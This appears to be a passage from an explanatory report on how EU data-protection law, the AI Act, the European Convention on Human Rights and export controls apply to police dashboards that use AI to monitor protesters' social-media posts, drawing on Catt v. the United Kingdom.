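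The bans have applied since February 2025. The 2026 amendments added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, but no new limits on monitoring speech. Breaking a ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Each member state decides how far these fines apply to its own public authorities, so a company that sells a monitoring dashboard may face larger fines than the police who use it.

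### Public posts are still personal data

EU data-protection law gives people more protection now, because it already applies to the dashboard whether or not the AI Act classifies it as high-risk. Which data-protection rules apply depends on why the police use the dashboard. A commander who uses it to prevent violence comes under the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs police work on crime and threats to public security. A press officer who uses it to protect the force's reputation, as the Langfang researchers proposed, would probably come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

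Both laws give special protection to data revealing political opinions. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that such protection also covers sensitive facts that someone could infer from other data. The case concerned a Lithuanian rule on publishing officials' declarations of interests, in which a partner's name could reveal a person's sexual orientation. Calling a tenant "angry about rent policy" could similarly reveal a political opinion, even if she never named a party.

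The GDPR lifts its ban on using such sensitive data if the person has "manifestly made" them public. Its other duties still apply, unlike under the Indian law, so the press officer needs a legal basis and a specific purpose, and must delete the data when that purpose no longer requires them. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that the exception applies only if users have clearly chosen to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. It therefore does not cover a tenant's messages to a closed group of neighbours, or a photograph of her at the march that a friend posts.

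The rules for the police are stricter in one respect. The police may process a person's political opinion only where strictly necessary and with safeguards, even if that person has made it public. They must also distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects and other people. A database that listed peaceful marchers alongside suspected arsonists without marking the difference would probably break this rule.

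A tenant can ask the police for her data, but they may refuse if an answer would harm an investigation. She can then ask the data-protection authority to check on her behalf. The authority can look at files that she can't see and order the police to correct or delete them, though it may be able to tell her only that it has made the check. She still needs some reason to think that a file exists.

### Legality, necessity and proportionality

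The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the UK, sets a broader test for any government that interferes with the rights to private life, expression or peaceful assembly. The interference must have a basis in law, and people must be able to foresee how officials may use that law. It must pursue a legitimate aim, such as preventing disorder or crime. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", which means that it meets a pressing need and does no more harm than the need justifies.

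The European Court of Human Rights applied this test to protest records in *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019). John Catt, a peace campaigner who was in his nineties when the court ruled, had attended demonstrations against an arms factory in Brighton. Some protesters there committed crimes, but Catt had no convictions. He asked the police for his data and learned that 66 entries in a database on "domestic extremism" mentioned him, mostly in reports about protests or other people. One entry recorded that he had sat on a folding chair and appeared to be sketching.

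The court was troubled by the vague legal basis for the database, especially the lack of a clear definition of "domestic extremism", but it decided the case on necessity. It accepted that the police had good reason to collect information on Catt, because he had repeatedly associated himself with a group whose protests could turn violent. But it found no pressing need to keep the information, because the police had no fixed time limit for deleting it, they considered him no danger to anyone, and records of political opinions required special protection. The judges ruled unanimously that keeping it had violated his right to private life.

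*Catt* suggests that using the dashboard to read posts before a march with a real risk of violence may be lawful, but keeping its account ranking after the march passes peacefully probably is not. The legal basis also matters, as the case of the Dutch army's monitoring centre showed. A general power to keep order may justify officers looking at a few posts, but it is a much weaker basis for automatically scoring thousands of people.

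Necessity also depends on accuracy. If the ranking mostly identifies sarcastic tenants, it does little to prevent violence, and the calibration dilemma suggests that adjusting the threshold won't fix this. The police would also have to show why less intrusive methods would not work, such as searching for explicit calls for violence or phoning the organisers to ask how many people they expected.

Catt won a case against his government in an international court, but a Chinese protester has no comparable way to challenge the government. China signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has not ratified it, and Chinese courts don't strike down laws for violating the constitution's guarantee of free speech.

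### What the rules miss

Aggregate monitoring can harm people without identifying any of them, as when Chengdu turned a weekend into working days to prevent a demonstration. In the EU, a score for a whole city could prompt a mayor to close a square. A protester could challenge the closure as a restriction on peaceful assembly, but the AI Act might not require anyone to test the score that prompted it.

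Police can also buy data. In the EU, they still need a legal basis when they do, and so does the seller. The AI Act bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying faces from the internet, but it has no similar ban on copying posts. A proposal in the US Congress would limit what American agencies can buy.

Intelligence agencies have the widest exemption. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. According to the European Commission, if police and an intelligence agency share the dashboard, the seller must treat it as high-risk whenever the police use is on the high-risk list, but the agency doesn't take on the duties of a user. The GDPR doesn't cover national security either, but the European Convention on Human Rights does.

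The AI Act also leaves a gap for exports, because it covers only systems that are sold or used in the EU or whose output is used there. It would not apply to a European company that sold the dashboard only to police outside the EU for use on people there, even if the company sold them a version that the Act bans in the EU.

A separate EU regulation has covered some of these sales since 2021. It applies to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses. A company may need a licence for surveillance technology that is not on the control list if the authorities warn it that a buyer may use the product for internal repression or serious human rights violations. A company that knows of such a use must report it. But this rule covers only products "specially designed" for covert surveillance. A seller could argue that its software falls outside the rule because it only analyses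 public posts and companies use it to find out what customers think.

In October 2019 the United States restricted sales to 28 Chinese police bodies and companies by putting them on a trade blacklist over repression in Xinjiang. China added personalised recommendation technology to its own list of restricted exports in 2020. This gives the state control over valuable technology but does little for people whom a foreign buyer might monitor. Such controls work best when a product has to pass through a seller or a customs office, but the code for the Qianyue monitoring tool relied mostly on an American model that anyone could download.
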